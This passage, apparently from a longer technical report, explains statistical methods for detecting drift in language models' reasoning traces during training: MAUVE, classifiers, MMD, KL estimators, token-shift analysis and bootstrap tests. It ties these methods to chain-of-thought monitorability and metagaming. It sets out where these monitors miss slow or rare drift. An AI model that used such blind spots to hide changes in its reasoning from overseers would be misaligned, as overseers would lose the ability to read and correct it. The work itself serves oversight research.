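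The chosen embedding model must stay the same for every checkpoint, because embedding each checkpoint's traces with that checkpoint would mix changes in the text with changes in how the model embeds text. A newer embedding model with a longer context could process whole traces, but its clusters might depend mainly on the subject of the problem. The histograms would then barely change even if the wording changed within each cluster, since every checkpoint answers the same problems.

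Developers can use Pimentel and colleagues' method to check for this before relying on the score. They can take traces from the first checkpoint, damage half of them in ways that drift might, and see whether the score falls. Useful tests include dropping articles, scattering stray tokens through one sentence in fifty, and replacing full sentences with fragments. If the score doesn't fall for one kind of damage, a steady score during training isn't evidence that this kind of drift is absent.

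Sample size and the number of clusters, k, affect the score together. By the earlier formula for chance divergence, (k − 1)/4N, two samples of 5,000 traces from an unchanged model would differ by about 0.025 nats across 500 clusters. Without smoothing, that difference alone would lower MAUVE from 1 to roughly 0.97. Fewer clusters reduce this effect but make the two bodies of text look closer than they are. On GPT-2's text, the ranking of the models was almost identical for values of k from 100 to 5,000.

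Pillutla and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 texts from each source and report that scores usually fall as samples grow. Chance variation alone would make scores rise with sample size, and the net effect depends on the number of clusters, k, and on the smoothing. Scores are therefore best compared at a constant sample size and k, with any change judged against the baseline spread. The clustering starts from random positions, so the whole calculation needs repeating with several seeds.

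MAUVE forms new clusters for each pair of texts it compares, so the scores for two checkpoints can differ partly because their clusters differ. Clustering the traces from all checkpoints once, together with the reference, removes this source of variation. It also makes the results easier to interpret, because the clusters stay the same across checkpoints and researchers can see which ones are growing.

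Suppose 1% of a later checkpoint's traces turn into gibberish and form their own cluster. This adds only about 0.0035 nats to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, much less than the 0.025 that chance contributes. But the cluster would hold 50 traces from the later checkpoint and none from the first, which is hard to overlook in a list of clusters ranked by change.

A MAUVE score can fall without traces becoming harder to read. The follow-up cites contrastive search, a way of choosing tokens that produced text human raters preferred to text from nucleus sampling, even though its MAUVE score was lower. The text was good but less varied than human writing, so its Type II error was large. Reinforcement learning could similarly lower the score by making a model present its solutions in one clear way.

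### Training a classifier to tell the texts apart

A classifier two-sample test checks whether a trained model can tell two bodies of text apart. A developer labels traces by checkpoint, trains a classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. If the two checkpoints produce similar text, the classifier will be right about half the time, which is no better than chance.

For equal numbers of traces from P and Q, the best possible accuracy is

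$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac14\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

In the example of opening words, where P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), the best rule is to guess Q whenever the trace begins with "First", which is right 70% of the time. With 1,000 independent test traces, if the model had not changed, accuracy would fall between 47% and 53% in about 95% of tests, so 56% would be good evidence of a change.

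The classifier's probabilities carry more information than its accuracy. If L is its average negative log probability for the correct label on the test traces, then, apart from sampling error,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)\ge\ln2-L$$

The two sides are equal for a perfect classifier. In the example, L is 0.59 and the difference is 0.10 nats, which is the Jensen-Shannon divergence calculated earlier. A real classifier gives a lower bound, which rises as the classifier improves. Unlike MAUVE, a classifier can use any feature of the text that helps, including missing articles.

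A classifier this sensitive will also use features that nobody cares about. A stray space after a tag or a slightly different average length could be enough for near-perfect accuracy. Pillutla and colleagues note a similar problem with images, where neural networks exploited small artefacts in generated pictures. They therefore trained only a linear classifier on fixed embeddings, which reduces the problem but again misses differences that the embedding doesn't capture.

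Classifier accuracy also approaches 100% quickly, so it barely separates settings whose texts are easy to detect. In the 2021 news tests, a classifier recognised 99.95% of texts correctly when Grover's smallest version used nucleus sampling and 99.45% when the next size up used ordinary sampling. MAUVE gave the two settings 0.70 and 0.79. The classifier was more sensitive than MAUVE for the largest version, where changing from ordinary to nucleus sampling cut the classifier's accuracy from 97.3% to 88.7% but raised MAUVE only from 0.808 to 0.813.

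A classifier comparing traces with textbook solutions would probably be right almost every time from the first checkpoint onwards, so its accuracy would have no room to rise as the traces drifted. Comparing two checkpoints works better because the format and the problems are the same. The test traces should come from problems outside the training set, so that the classifier can't succeed by memorizing particular solutions. Each pair of checkpoints needs its own classifier, and each classifier may rely on different features. A linear classifier on word counts is also worth training, because its largest weights show which words distinguish the later checkpoint.

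### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, needs neither clusters nor a trained classifier. It requires only a function s(a, b), called a kernel, that says how similar two texts are. The measure compares the similarity of texts from the same source with the similarity of texts from different sources:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[s(p,p')]+\mathbb{E}[s(q,q')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[s(p,q)]$$

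Here p and p′ are independent texts from P, and q and q′ are independent texts from Q. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

Take the opening words again, and let the similarity be 1 for two traces with the same opening and 0 otherwise. Two human traces match half the time, two model traces match 82% of the time, and a human trace matches a model trace half the time:

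$$0.5+0.82-2\times0.5=0.32$$

With this kernel, the result is simply the sum of the squared differences in proportion, which is four times the $D_2$ measure that Gerlach and colleagues recommended for its small bias. For embeddings, a common kernel is

$$s(a,b)=e^{-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where σ sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. If σ is very large, every pair of traces looks alike, and if it is very small, no two do. A usual starting point is the median distance between vectors.

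MMD has an advantage for small samples. Averaging only over pairs of different texts gives an estimate whose expected value is zero for an unchanged model, whatever the sample size. Histogram comparisons lack this property because chance always makes the histograms differ a little. A permutation test shows how much MMD varies by chance. A developer randomly swaps or keeps the checkpoint labels on each problem's two traces, recalculates MMD over all the problems, and repeats the whole procedure a thousand times. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

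However, squaring makes MMD insensitive to rare changes. If 1% of traces turn into gibberish, the simple kernel above gives at most 0.0002, which is 0.01% of its maximum of 2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence would reach 0.5% of its maximum. The value of MMD also depends on the kernel, so a developer can compare it across checkpoints only if σ and the embedding model stay fixed. Like MAUVE's single score, MMD doesn't separate new habits from lost ones.

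The papers on MAUVE did not test MMD on text, but they tested the Fréchet distance, which also compares clouds of vectors without clustering. It treats each cloud as a bell-shaped distribution and compares their means and spreads. As GPT-2's texts grew longer and less coherent, the Fréchet distance indicated that they were getting closer to human writing. MMD assumes no particular shape and might not have this problem, but the result is a reason to test MMD on deliberately damaged traces first.

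## Measuring divergence from the base model

Counting words, clustering embeddings and training classifiers all work around the fact that nobody knows how likely a person would be to write a given trace. Anyone with a base model's weights, however, can run the trace through the model and read off the probability of each token. Comparing a checkpoint with its base model therefore requires one extra pass through the base model per trace, with no counting or clustering. The two models must share a tokenizer, as they nearly always do.

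However, a base model is an imperfect stand-in for human writing. A purely pretrained model can come close in some respects. Reinhart and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 3 used grammatical features at nearly human rates. But many models have already learned from model-written reasoning before the training under study begins. In OLMo-3, a training stage that included reasoning traces raised the rate of "wait" about a hundredfold before reinforcement learning started. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) included among its base models a version of Llama that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. If further training left such a model unchanged, its divergence from the base would be zero, but its traces would be as far from human writing as before. If training instead made the traces more like human writing, the divergence could rise.

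### Estimating the divergence from log-probability ratios

Write π for the checkpoint, π₀ for the base model and y for a whole response, meaning the trace and the answer together. The KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But it is also the average of a log ratio over the responses that the checkpoint writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

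A developer can therefore sample some responses from the checkpoint and average their log ratios. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so each log ratio is a sum over tokens:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\sum_n \ln\frac{\pi(y_n\mid y_{<n})}{\pi_0(y_n\mid y_{<n})}$$

Here $y_{<n}$ stands for the prompt and all the tokens before the n-th. This estimator is right on average if the responses are sampled from the checkpoint at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded. But it is noisy, and a small sample can give a negative result even though KL divergence is never negative.

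*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes a less noisy alternative, averaging half the squared log ratio. This estimate is biased, but the bias is small when the two models are close. If a checkpoint opens with "First" 55% of the time and the base model does so 50% of the time, the true divergence and the approximation are both 0.0050 nats. If the checkpoint does so 90% of the time, the true divergence is 0.37 nats and the approximation is 0.28.

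Schulman's unbiased version adds a correction to the log ratio. With r = π₀(y)/π(y), it averages

$$\ln\frac1r+(r-1)$$

The average of r over the checkpoint's own samples is 1, so the correction averages to zero. The expression is never negative, because ln r is never greater than r − 1.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise in another way. At each position, both models give a probability to every token in the vocabulary, not just to the one that the checkpoint happened to write. Their estimator uses all of these probabilities to compute the exact divergence for the next token, then adds up the results:

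$$\sum_n\sum_v \pi(v\mid y_{<n})\ln\frac{\pi(v\mid y_{<n})}{\pi_0(v\mid y_{<n})}$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. The only remaining source of chance is which text the checkpoint wrote up to each point.

The table below applies three of these estimators to a made-up trace of four tokens. To keep the sums short, each position allows only the token shown and one alternative. The table applies Schulman's unbiased formula to each token separately.

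| Token written | Probability under π | Probability under π₀ | Simple | Schulman | Exact per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| , | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.47 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fails | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Total | | | 1.61 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

For "Wait", the simple estimator gives ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 1.39. Schulman's formula adds 0.1/0.4 − 1 = −0.75, and the exact divergence is

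$$0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.1}+0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.9}\approx 0.31$$

The three totals differ because they come from a single trace. Averaged over enough traces, they would agree.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a version of GPT-2 they had trained to write positive film reviews. They sampled 4,000 continuations of each of 512 openings. With one continuation per opening, the simple estimator gave an average of 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The exact per-position estimator gave the same average with a standard deviation of 0.11. Doubling the number of samples would reduce the simple estimator's standard deviation by about as much.

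Schulman's unbiased formula did much worse, with an average of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54. Occasionally the trained model wrote a negative review that was far more probable under the original model, which made r enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute the error in the average to numerical instability. Choosing the best weight for the correction removed the instability but did not improve on the simple estimator. Amini and colleagues applied the formula to whole continuations, but training software often applies it token by token. The ratio for one token is rarely as extreme as for a whole text, so the formula may behave better when applied that way.

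Amini and colleagues also state that their estimator never has a higher variance than the simple one. This is true at each position but can be false for the total. Suppose the checkpoint picks one of two first tokens with equal probability and then always writes the same second token. The base model gives the first tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and it gives the second token a probability of 0.25 after the more likely first token and 1 after the other. Each of the two possible texts then has a probability of 0.5 under the checkpoint and 0.2 under the base model, so the simple estimator is exactly right every time, while the per-position total depends on which first token was picked. Such cases are probably unusual in practice, but it is easy to compute both estimates and compare their spread.

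### Totals and averages per token

KL divergence adds up over tokens, so longer traces tend to have larger totals. Many training logs record the average per token instead, which can look reassuringly small even when the total is large.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Over 190 steps, the average response grew from about 850 to 1,330 tokens, while the smoothed KL divergence from the starting model stayed below 0.004. A figure that small is presumably an average per token. If so, the total over 1,330 tokens could reach 5.3 nats, at which point a typical response would be about 200 times as probable under the trained model as under the original. If the average per token had stayed constant, the growth in length would still have raised the total by 56%.

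Filler can also lower the average per token. If a model adds 1,000 tokens of boilerplate to a 1,000-token trace, and both models give the boilerplate a probability near 1, the average halves even though the original text is unchanged. It therefore helps to report the total, the average and the length together.

The result also depends on the method of averaging. If a 1,000-token trace totals 10 nats and a 4,000-token trace totals 20, dividing all the nats by all the tokens gives 0.006 nats per token, while averaging the two traces' per-token values gives 0.0075. Comparing a series of checkpoints requires using the same method for all of them.

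### Which model's text to score

The estimates so far are of KL(π||π₀), because they use text sampled from the checkpoint. To estimate KL(π₀||π), a developer samples from the base model and swaps the two models in the formula. As in comparisons with human text, KL(π||π₀) is better for finding strange new wording, and KL(π₀||π) is better for finding wording the checkpoint has lost.

Researchers have published figures for both directions of KL divergence. Amini and colleagues measured KL(π||π₀), which is also the direction normally used in penalties that discourage drift in training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used KL(π₀||π) to predict how much a model forgets, and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) used the same direction when checking that prediction.

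Sampling from the base model lets a developer reuse one set of traces for every checkpoint. The base model's log probabilities then cancel when the developer subtracts one checkpoint's result from another's, which removes some of the noise.

Using text from the wrong source is an easy mistake. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, its version of Schulman's per-token estimator is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the right model. On other text, such as human solutions, it still gives a plausible, non-negative number, but that number doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

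### Separating the trace from the answer

A model's responses can diverge from the base model's without any change in its reasoning text. For instance, training might teach it to put its final answer in a box. The chain rule for KL divergence separates the two kinds of change. For a trace t and an answer a,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(t,a)\,\|\,\pi_0(t,a)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(t)\,\|\,\pi_0(t)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(a\mid t)\,\|\,\pi_0(a\mid t)\big)\Big]$$

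All the probabilities also depend on the prompt, which the formula omits. The trace term compares how the two models reason. The answer term compares how they would answer given the same trace, averaged over traces sampled from the checkpoint.

The total divergence is a sum over tokens, so it is simple to split between the trace and the answer. The trace includes every token through the marker that closes it, and the answer is everything after. If the summed log ratios average 5.0 nats for the trace and 1.2 for the answer, the reasoning text accounts for 5.0 of the 6.2 total. Some models write their reasoning and answer as one continuous response, so the developer needs a rule for where the answer begins.

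Only the term for the trace measures a change in the reasoning text, but the term for the answer can still be informative. Suppose, after the same trace, the checkpoint assigns the answer 82 a probability of 0.95 and the base model assigns it 0.5. The checkpoint may be better at drawing conclusions, or the trace may contain words whose meaning changed during training. A large answer term is therefore a reason to read the traces for words used in a new sense.

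### Better reasoning, lost variety and strange wording

Even the divergence of the traces does not measure how strange they are. Suppose the base model solves a problem 40% of the time, and training produces a model that always solves it. Shenfeld and colleagues show that the always-correct model closest to the base in KL(π||π₀) writes the base model's correct responses in their original proportions and no others. Each correct response becomes 2.5 times as probable, so the divergence is ln 2.5, or about 0.92 nats, even though the base model could have produced every one of these responses.

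No perfectly accurate model can have a smaller divergence on that problem. More generally, if accuracy on a problem rises from a to b, the total divergence must be at least

$$b\ln\frac ba+(1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

A rise from 40% to 80% gives about 0.33 nats. The rest of a measured divergence can also arise without strange wording. If the base model had 100 equally probable ways to word a solution and the checkpoint always used the clearest one, that alone would add ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

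Part of this ambiguity goes away if the developer reports both parts of KL(π||π₀), which is the surprisal of the checkpoint's text under the base model (its average negative log probability) minus the entropy of the checkpoint's output. The figures below are invented and are in nats per token:

| | Surprisal under the base model | Entropy of the output | KL(π‖π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
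| Checkpoint A | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Checkpoint B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Both checkpoints have the same divergence from the base model. Checkpoint A's text is less varied, and more probable under the base model than the base model's own output. Checkpoint B's text is as varied as before but less probable under the base model. Strange wording is more likely to explain the divergence in B than in A, although B might have learned a good method that the base model seldom used. Someone has to read the traces to tell which explanation is right.

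### Does the divergence predict forgetting?

The best evidence that divergence from the base model matters in practice concerns forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The model had already learned to follow instructions, so "base" here means only the starting point. Reinforcement learning improved the model at its new task and hardly changed its scores on the other benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses, caused much more forgetting for the same improvement.

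KL(π₀||π), measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A quadratic curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71), and for 96% in a small image-recognition experiment that could be run many times. In that experiment, the opposite direction, KL(π||π₀), accounted for 93%, while measures of how far the model's weights had moved accounted for at most 58%.

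Another test makes it more likely that the divergence itself affects forgetting, and not just the training method. In the image experiment, the network had to indicate whether a digit was odd or even, and any digit of the same parity counted as a correct answer. Shenfeld and colleagues could therefore calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the original network's output. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

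"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" suggests that reinforcement learning stays close to the base model because it trains on the model's own samples. It can only make text the model already writes more or less likely, while supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards text from any source. The paper proves, for a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning converges on the perfectly accurate model closest to the base. The proof measures closeness by KL(π||π₀), where π is the trained model and π₀ is the base, but the opposite direction, KL(π₀||π), best predicted forgetting.

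Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. They trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families by reinforcement learning and by two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. For the smallest model in each family, they estimated KL(π₀||π) from 100 examples per task. Across the 18 combinations of model, task and method, the correlation between this estimate and forgetting was 0.52. A straight-line fit therefore accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, although this isn't strictly comparable with the 71% from a quadratic curve.

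Some of their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model show why the correlation is not higher. MMLU tests general knowledge, and Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle. "Drop" is the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Training method | MMLU: KL | MMLU: drop | Countdown: KL | Countdown: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's responses | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
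| Fine-tuning on its own correct responses | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

For every model and task, reinforcement learning had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting, as *RL's Razor* would predict. But in four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of fine-tuning, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting. Divergence is an even less reliable guide to forgetting across tasks. The Qwen model lost almost nothing after a divergence of 34.9 on Countdown, yet lost 14 points after a divergence of 3.0 on MMLU. Differences in response length may partly explain this, since figures this large are presumably summed over whole responses.

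Together, the two studies support tracking the divergence on a fixed set of prompts, where a sudden rise may be an early sign of lost abilities. They give no threshold that applies to every task, and neither measured whether the reasoning became harder to read.

### What a KL penalty holds in place

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning. As Chen and colleagues write it, training maximises

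$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where r(y) is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model for this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The probability of every correct response rises by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, relative to every incorrect one, so a correct trace that was a thousand times as probable as another correct trace under the base model remains so. In theory, the penalty therefore leaves the wording of correct traces almost unchanged. A strange style could become more common only if traces written in it were correct more often than traces in ordinary wording.

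Real training may end far from this ideal because a weak penalty does little to discourage divergence. With β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, a model 100 nats from the base receives a penalty of only 0.1, which solving one more problem in ten would offset. With β = 0.05, the value in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for the same divergence would be 5, which is more than any reward could offset.

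The penalty also limits total divergence regardless of where it occurs. Suppose a model starts writing one odd word in every trace, where the base model would write it once in 10,000 times. This adds ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, to the divergence and lowers the reward by about 0.009 when β is 0.001. In a 1,000-token trace, the average divergence per token would rise by less than 0.01 nats, and readers would notice the word long before the penalty had much effect on it.

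The penalty preserves the base model's habits whether or not they resemble human writing, and it applies only to the prompts used in training. If developers periodically replace the reference model, as DeepSeek did, they need to measure divergence from the original base model separately.

A penalty on divergence can still help preserve fluency, and it kept most of the speaker's fluency in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game. But low divergence in a run with a penalty doesn't show that the penalty caused it. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, and reinforcement learning still kept the model closer to the base than fine-tuning did. When Chen and colleagues removed their penalty, the balance between learning and forgetting stayed much the same, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues' run had a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and a divergence below 0.004,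 so the penalty was at most 0.000004 per token and probably had little influence.

The choice of estimator also affects training. When Amini and colleagues used their per-position estimator for the penalty in the film-review task, results varied less between runs. They then trained 18 models with each estimator at various penalty strengths. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence, 76% were trained with the per-position estimator.

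### Finding the tokens behind the divergence

Zhang and colleagues used token-shift analysis to find which words had changed, which a single total does not show. The trained model writes a response at temperature 0, always choosing its most probable token, and the researcher looks up how the base model ranked each chosen token at that point. A position is unshifted if the base model also ranked the token first, marginal if it ranked the token second or third, and shifted if it ranked the token lower.

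| | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After GRPO, the shifted tokens were mostly words about calculation and reasoning, such as "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined". After supervised fine-tuning, they included more words from task descriptions, such as "requested" and "allowed". Zhang and colleagues conclude that GRPO made small, targeted changes to how the model reasons, while fine-tuning also taught it the style of the training text.

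The percentages are stronger evidence than the interpretation of the words, because Zhang and colleagues display the shifted words as word clouds without comparing them to how often each word occurs overall. "Count" and "sum" would be common in almost any solution to their problems. The percentages are also limited, because the fine-tuned models had about 1,500 training steps and the GRPO models 190, so the models differ in training length as well as method. Ranks miss many changes in probability, since a token that rises from 40% to 99% can rank first both times. A shifted share of 0.2% is still two positions in every 1,000 tokens, enough to include a word as rare as "watchers", which made up only 0.012% of the later checkpoint's words in the earlier invented table of word frequencies.

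The exact divergence at each position gives a finer picture than ranks. A developer who already computes it can find the most important changes in four steps:

1. Keep only the positions inside the trace.
2. Rank the positions by divergence and read the largest ones in context.
3. Add up the divergence for each word written, and note how many different problems it comes from. This finds words that contribute a little in many places.
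4. At each high-ranking position, list the tokens whose probability rose or fell most between the base model and the checkpoint.

The fourth step is necessary because a large divergence doesn't always mean that the token in the text became more probable. In the four-token example, the comma's position contributes 0.22 nats even though the comma became less probable and its unnamed alternative became more probable. The same step can reveal words that the checkpoint has stopped using, which never appear in its own traces.

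Repeated oddities are harder to find this way because the base model's probabilities depend on everything earlier in the trace, and language models readily continue recent patterns. The first "watchers" in a trace may have a very low probability under the base model, but by the fourth the word may be quite predictable. Most of the divergence then falls on the first use, and a long garbled passage can look less unusual as it goes on. To check for this, a developer can rescore a suspicious passage under the base model with only the prompt before it. If its probability falls much more than that of ordinary passages rescored the same way, the earlier text was masking part of the change.

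## Detecting slow drift: corpus measures against per-trace scores

Suppose a word's frequency rises from 20 to 50 occurrences per million words during training, and a developer has 5,000 traces of 1,000 words each from the first checkpoint and the same from the last. Each sample contains five million words, so the word occurs 100 times in the first and 250 times in the second. At least 98% of the earlier traces and 95% of the later ones don't contain it at all.

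A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about the drift from a single trace. If the word's occurrences are spread randomly across traces, 2.0% of the earlier traces and 4.9% of the later ones contain it. The best rule for guessing a trace's checkpoint from this word alone would be right 51.4% of the time.

The totals are much more informative. If occurrences are independent, the standard error of the difference between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum:

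$$z=\frac{250-100}{\sqrt{250+100}}\approx 8.0$$

Chance would almost never produce a difference of eight standard errors.

### Resampling whole traces

In real traces, however, occurrences tend to cluster. Suppose that every trace containing the word uses it ten times. The 100 occurrences then come from 10 traces and the 250 from 25, so the comparison is really between 10 and 25:

$$z=\frac{25-10}{\sqrt{25+10}}\approx 2.5$$

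Clustering has multiplied the variance by ten. For a rare word, this inflation factor is roughly

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i^2}{\sum_i c_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of times that trace i uses the word. The squares mean that one trace can dominate. If a single later trace repeated the word 150 times and another 100 traces used it once each, the rise would be only about one standard error.

The developer doesn't need to work out the clustering beforehand. Resampling whole traces, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap, takes it into account automatically:

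1. Draw 5,000 traces at random from the earlier sample, returning each one before the next draw, so that some turn up several times and others not at all. Do the same with the later sample.
2. Compute the word's rate in each set and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the differences estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form an approximate confidence interval.

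| Later occurrences | z | Interval for the rise, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 250 traces, one use each | 8.0 | 23 to 37 |
| 25 traces, ten uses each | 2.5 | 7 to 53 |
| One trace with 150 uses, 100 with one each | 1.0 | includes zero |

In the last case, about 37% of the resampled sets leave out the one repetitive trace, and those sets show no rise. Resampling individual words instead of traces would give a z-score near 8 in all three cases.

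If both checkpoints answered the same problems, it is better to resample problems, keeping each problem's traces together, because a problem that requires an unusual word will require it at both checkpoints. For a total such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the random splits used to estimate the baseline spread are safer than resampling with replacement, which drops some rare words and so adds to the upward bias.

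### What an average score can detect

Per-trace scores can also be averaged over 5,000 traces, so corpus-level measures have no advantage in sampling error. For example, the number of times a trace uses "watchers" is a per-trace score, and its average over equally long traces gives the word's rate. But a developer has to know which word to count, and in OpenAI's study of metagaming, finding "watchers" took extensive manual review.

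An average score can reveal only changes that affect the individual scores. Suppose a judge scores legibility from 0 to 4 and deducts a full point from every trace that contains the word. If the occurrences were scattered at random, the average would fall by 0.029 points. If scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.01, so the fall would be 2.9 standard errors. Even when the judge penalizes every trace that contains the word, the average is much less sensitive than a count of the word.

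Existing rubrics give a judge little reason to react to slow drift. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* bases its legibility score on whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the reasoning. A trace can be legible even if it is confused, explores wrong paths or reveals little about the final answer. It must be in the language of the prompt, so a shift from English into Chinese would lower the score, but more frequent use of an ordinary English word would not.

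The relation between an average and a distribution can be stated exactly. If a score f lies between 0 and 1, and P and Q are the distributions of traces at two checkpoints, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\mathbb{E}_P[f]\big|\;\le\;\frac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Apart from sampling error, a change in the average therefore proves that the distribution has changed, but the distribution can also change while the average stays the same. Suppose a model starts out with ten equally common ways of setting out a solution, all of them clear, and ends up always using the same one. Every trace scores 4 out of 4 throughout, and no single trace shows that the other nine layouts have disappeared. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the starting and final distributions of layouts is 0.53 nats, about three quarters of its maximum.

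Whenever two distributions differ, some per-trace score has a different average under each. One example is the output of a good classifier trained to tell the two checkpoints apart, but training it requires a corpus-level comparison of the two collections. Giving a judge fifty traces at once would help with the ten layouts, because the judge could compare traces with each other. It would not help much with a word that occurs 50 times per million, because fifty traces would contain it only two or three times.

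### Estimating a share without classifying the texts

Research on model-written text shows how much a collection can reveal when its members can't be classified one by one. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, wanted to know how much of the peer review at AI conferences came from language models. They treated the reviews as a mixture in which a share α has the distribution Q of model-written text and the rest has the distribution P of human text. They then chose the α that made the observed sentences most probable, by maximising

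$$\sum_i \ln\big[(1-\alpha)P(x_i)+\alpha Q(x_i)\big]$$

To estimate P, they used reviews from before the release of ChatGPT. For Q, they had a model review papers under the instructions that human reviewers had received. They recorded only which adjectives each sentence contained, and calculated its probability as

$$P(x)=\prod_{t\in x}p(t)\prod_{t\notin x}\big(1-p(t)\big)$$

where p(t) is the share of human sentences that contain the adjective t. Adjectives gave more stable results than other kinds of word.

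A simplified case with a single word shows why this works. Suppose that 1% of human sentences and 9% of model-written sentences contain the word, and that it appears in 3% of the sentences under study. The estimated share is

$$\alpha=\frac{3-1}{9-1}=25\%$$

With 100,000 independent sentences, this estimate is accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points. Individual sentences are still hard to classify. A sentence with the word has a 75% chance of being model-written, and one without it has a 23% chance. Labelling each sentence with its more likely source would mark only 3% as model-written, far below the true share.

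On mixtures with known proportions, Liang and colleagues' method had less than a third of the error of existing detectors. They estimated that models had written or substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for one 2024 conference and 16.9% for another. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant change. "Meticulous" became 34.7 times as likely to occur in a sentence of the 2024 conference reviews, but a single occurrence was weak evidence of who wrote the review.

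The same estimator could track a training run, with the first checkpoint's traces as P and the last one's as Q. An α of 25% for a checkpoint in between would mean that its word use is about a quarter of the way from the first checkpoint's to the last's. It would not mean that a quarter of the traces had changed, because a small shift in every trace can produce the same frequencies. Because the method needs examples of the drifted text, and here takes them from the last checkpoint, it can't reveal a habit that appears halfway through training and is gone by the end.

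*AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) applies this estimator to academic publications and adds two checks that would suit reasoning traces. The first is a placebo test on publications from 2021, before ChatGPT, where the estimated share should be close to zero. A developer could run the same test on a second sample from the first checkpoint. The second check computes each estimate twice, with a reference pooled over all countries and fields and with one specific to the group. If the two estimates differ greatly, the pooled estimate may partly reflect the group's ordinary style rather than a model's influence.

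### Ranking single texts is a different task

A measure can be good at picking out individual texts but poor at describing a whole collection. Chang and colleagues found this when they tested whether measures of drift could predict a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar text. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on one kind of text at a time and tested it on others. In two of the tasks, the model classified product reviews by whether they were positive, with the reviews divided by product category in one task and by year in the other. In the third, it classified the logical relation between two sentences from sources such as fiction and telephone calls.

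For each measure, they computed the distance of every test example from the training data. They then fitted a curve that turned this distance into a probability that the model would get the example right. They averaged these probabilities over a test set to predict the model's accuracy on it.

The results below compare the distance between the trained model's embeddings against a combination of the three linguistic measures (vocabulary, structure and meaning). The ranking score is the probability that an example the model got right ranks above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is chance. The error is in predicting accuracy on whole test sets, relative to the error from assuming that accuracy would not change.

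| | Product categories | Review years | Sentence relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, embedding distance | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Ranking, linguistic measures | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Error, embedding distance | 82% | 237% | 142% |
| Error, linguistic measures | 52% | 85% | 81% |

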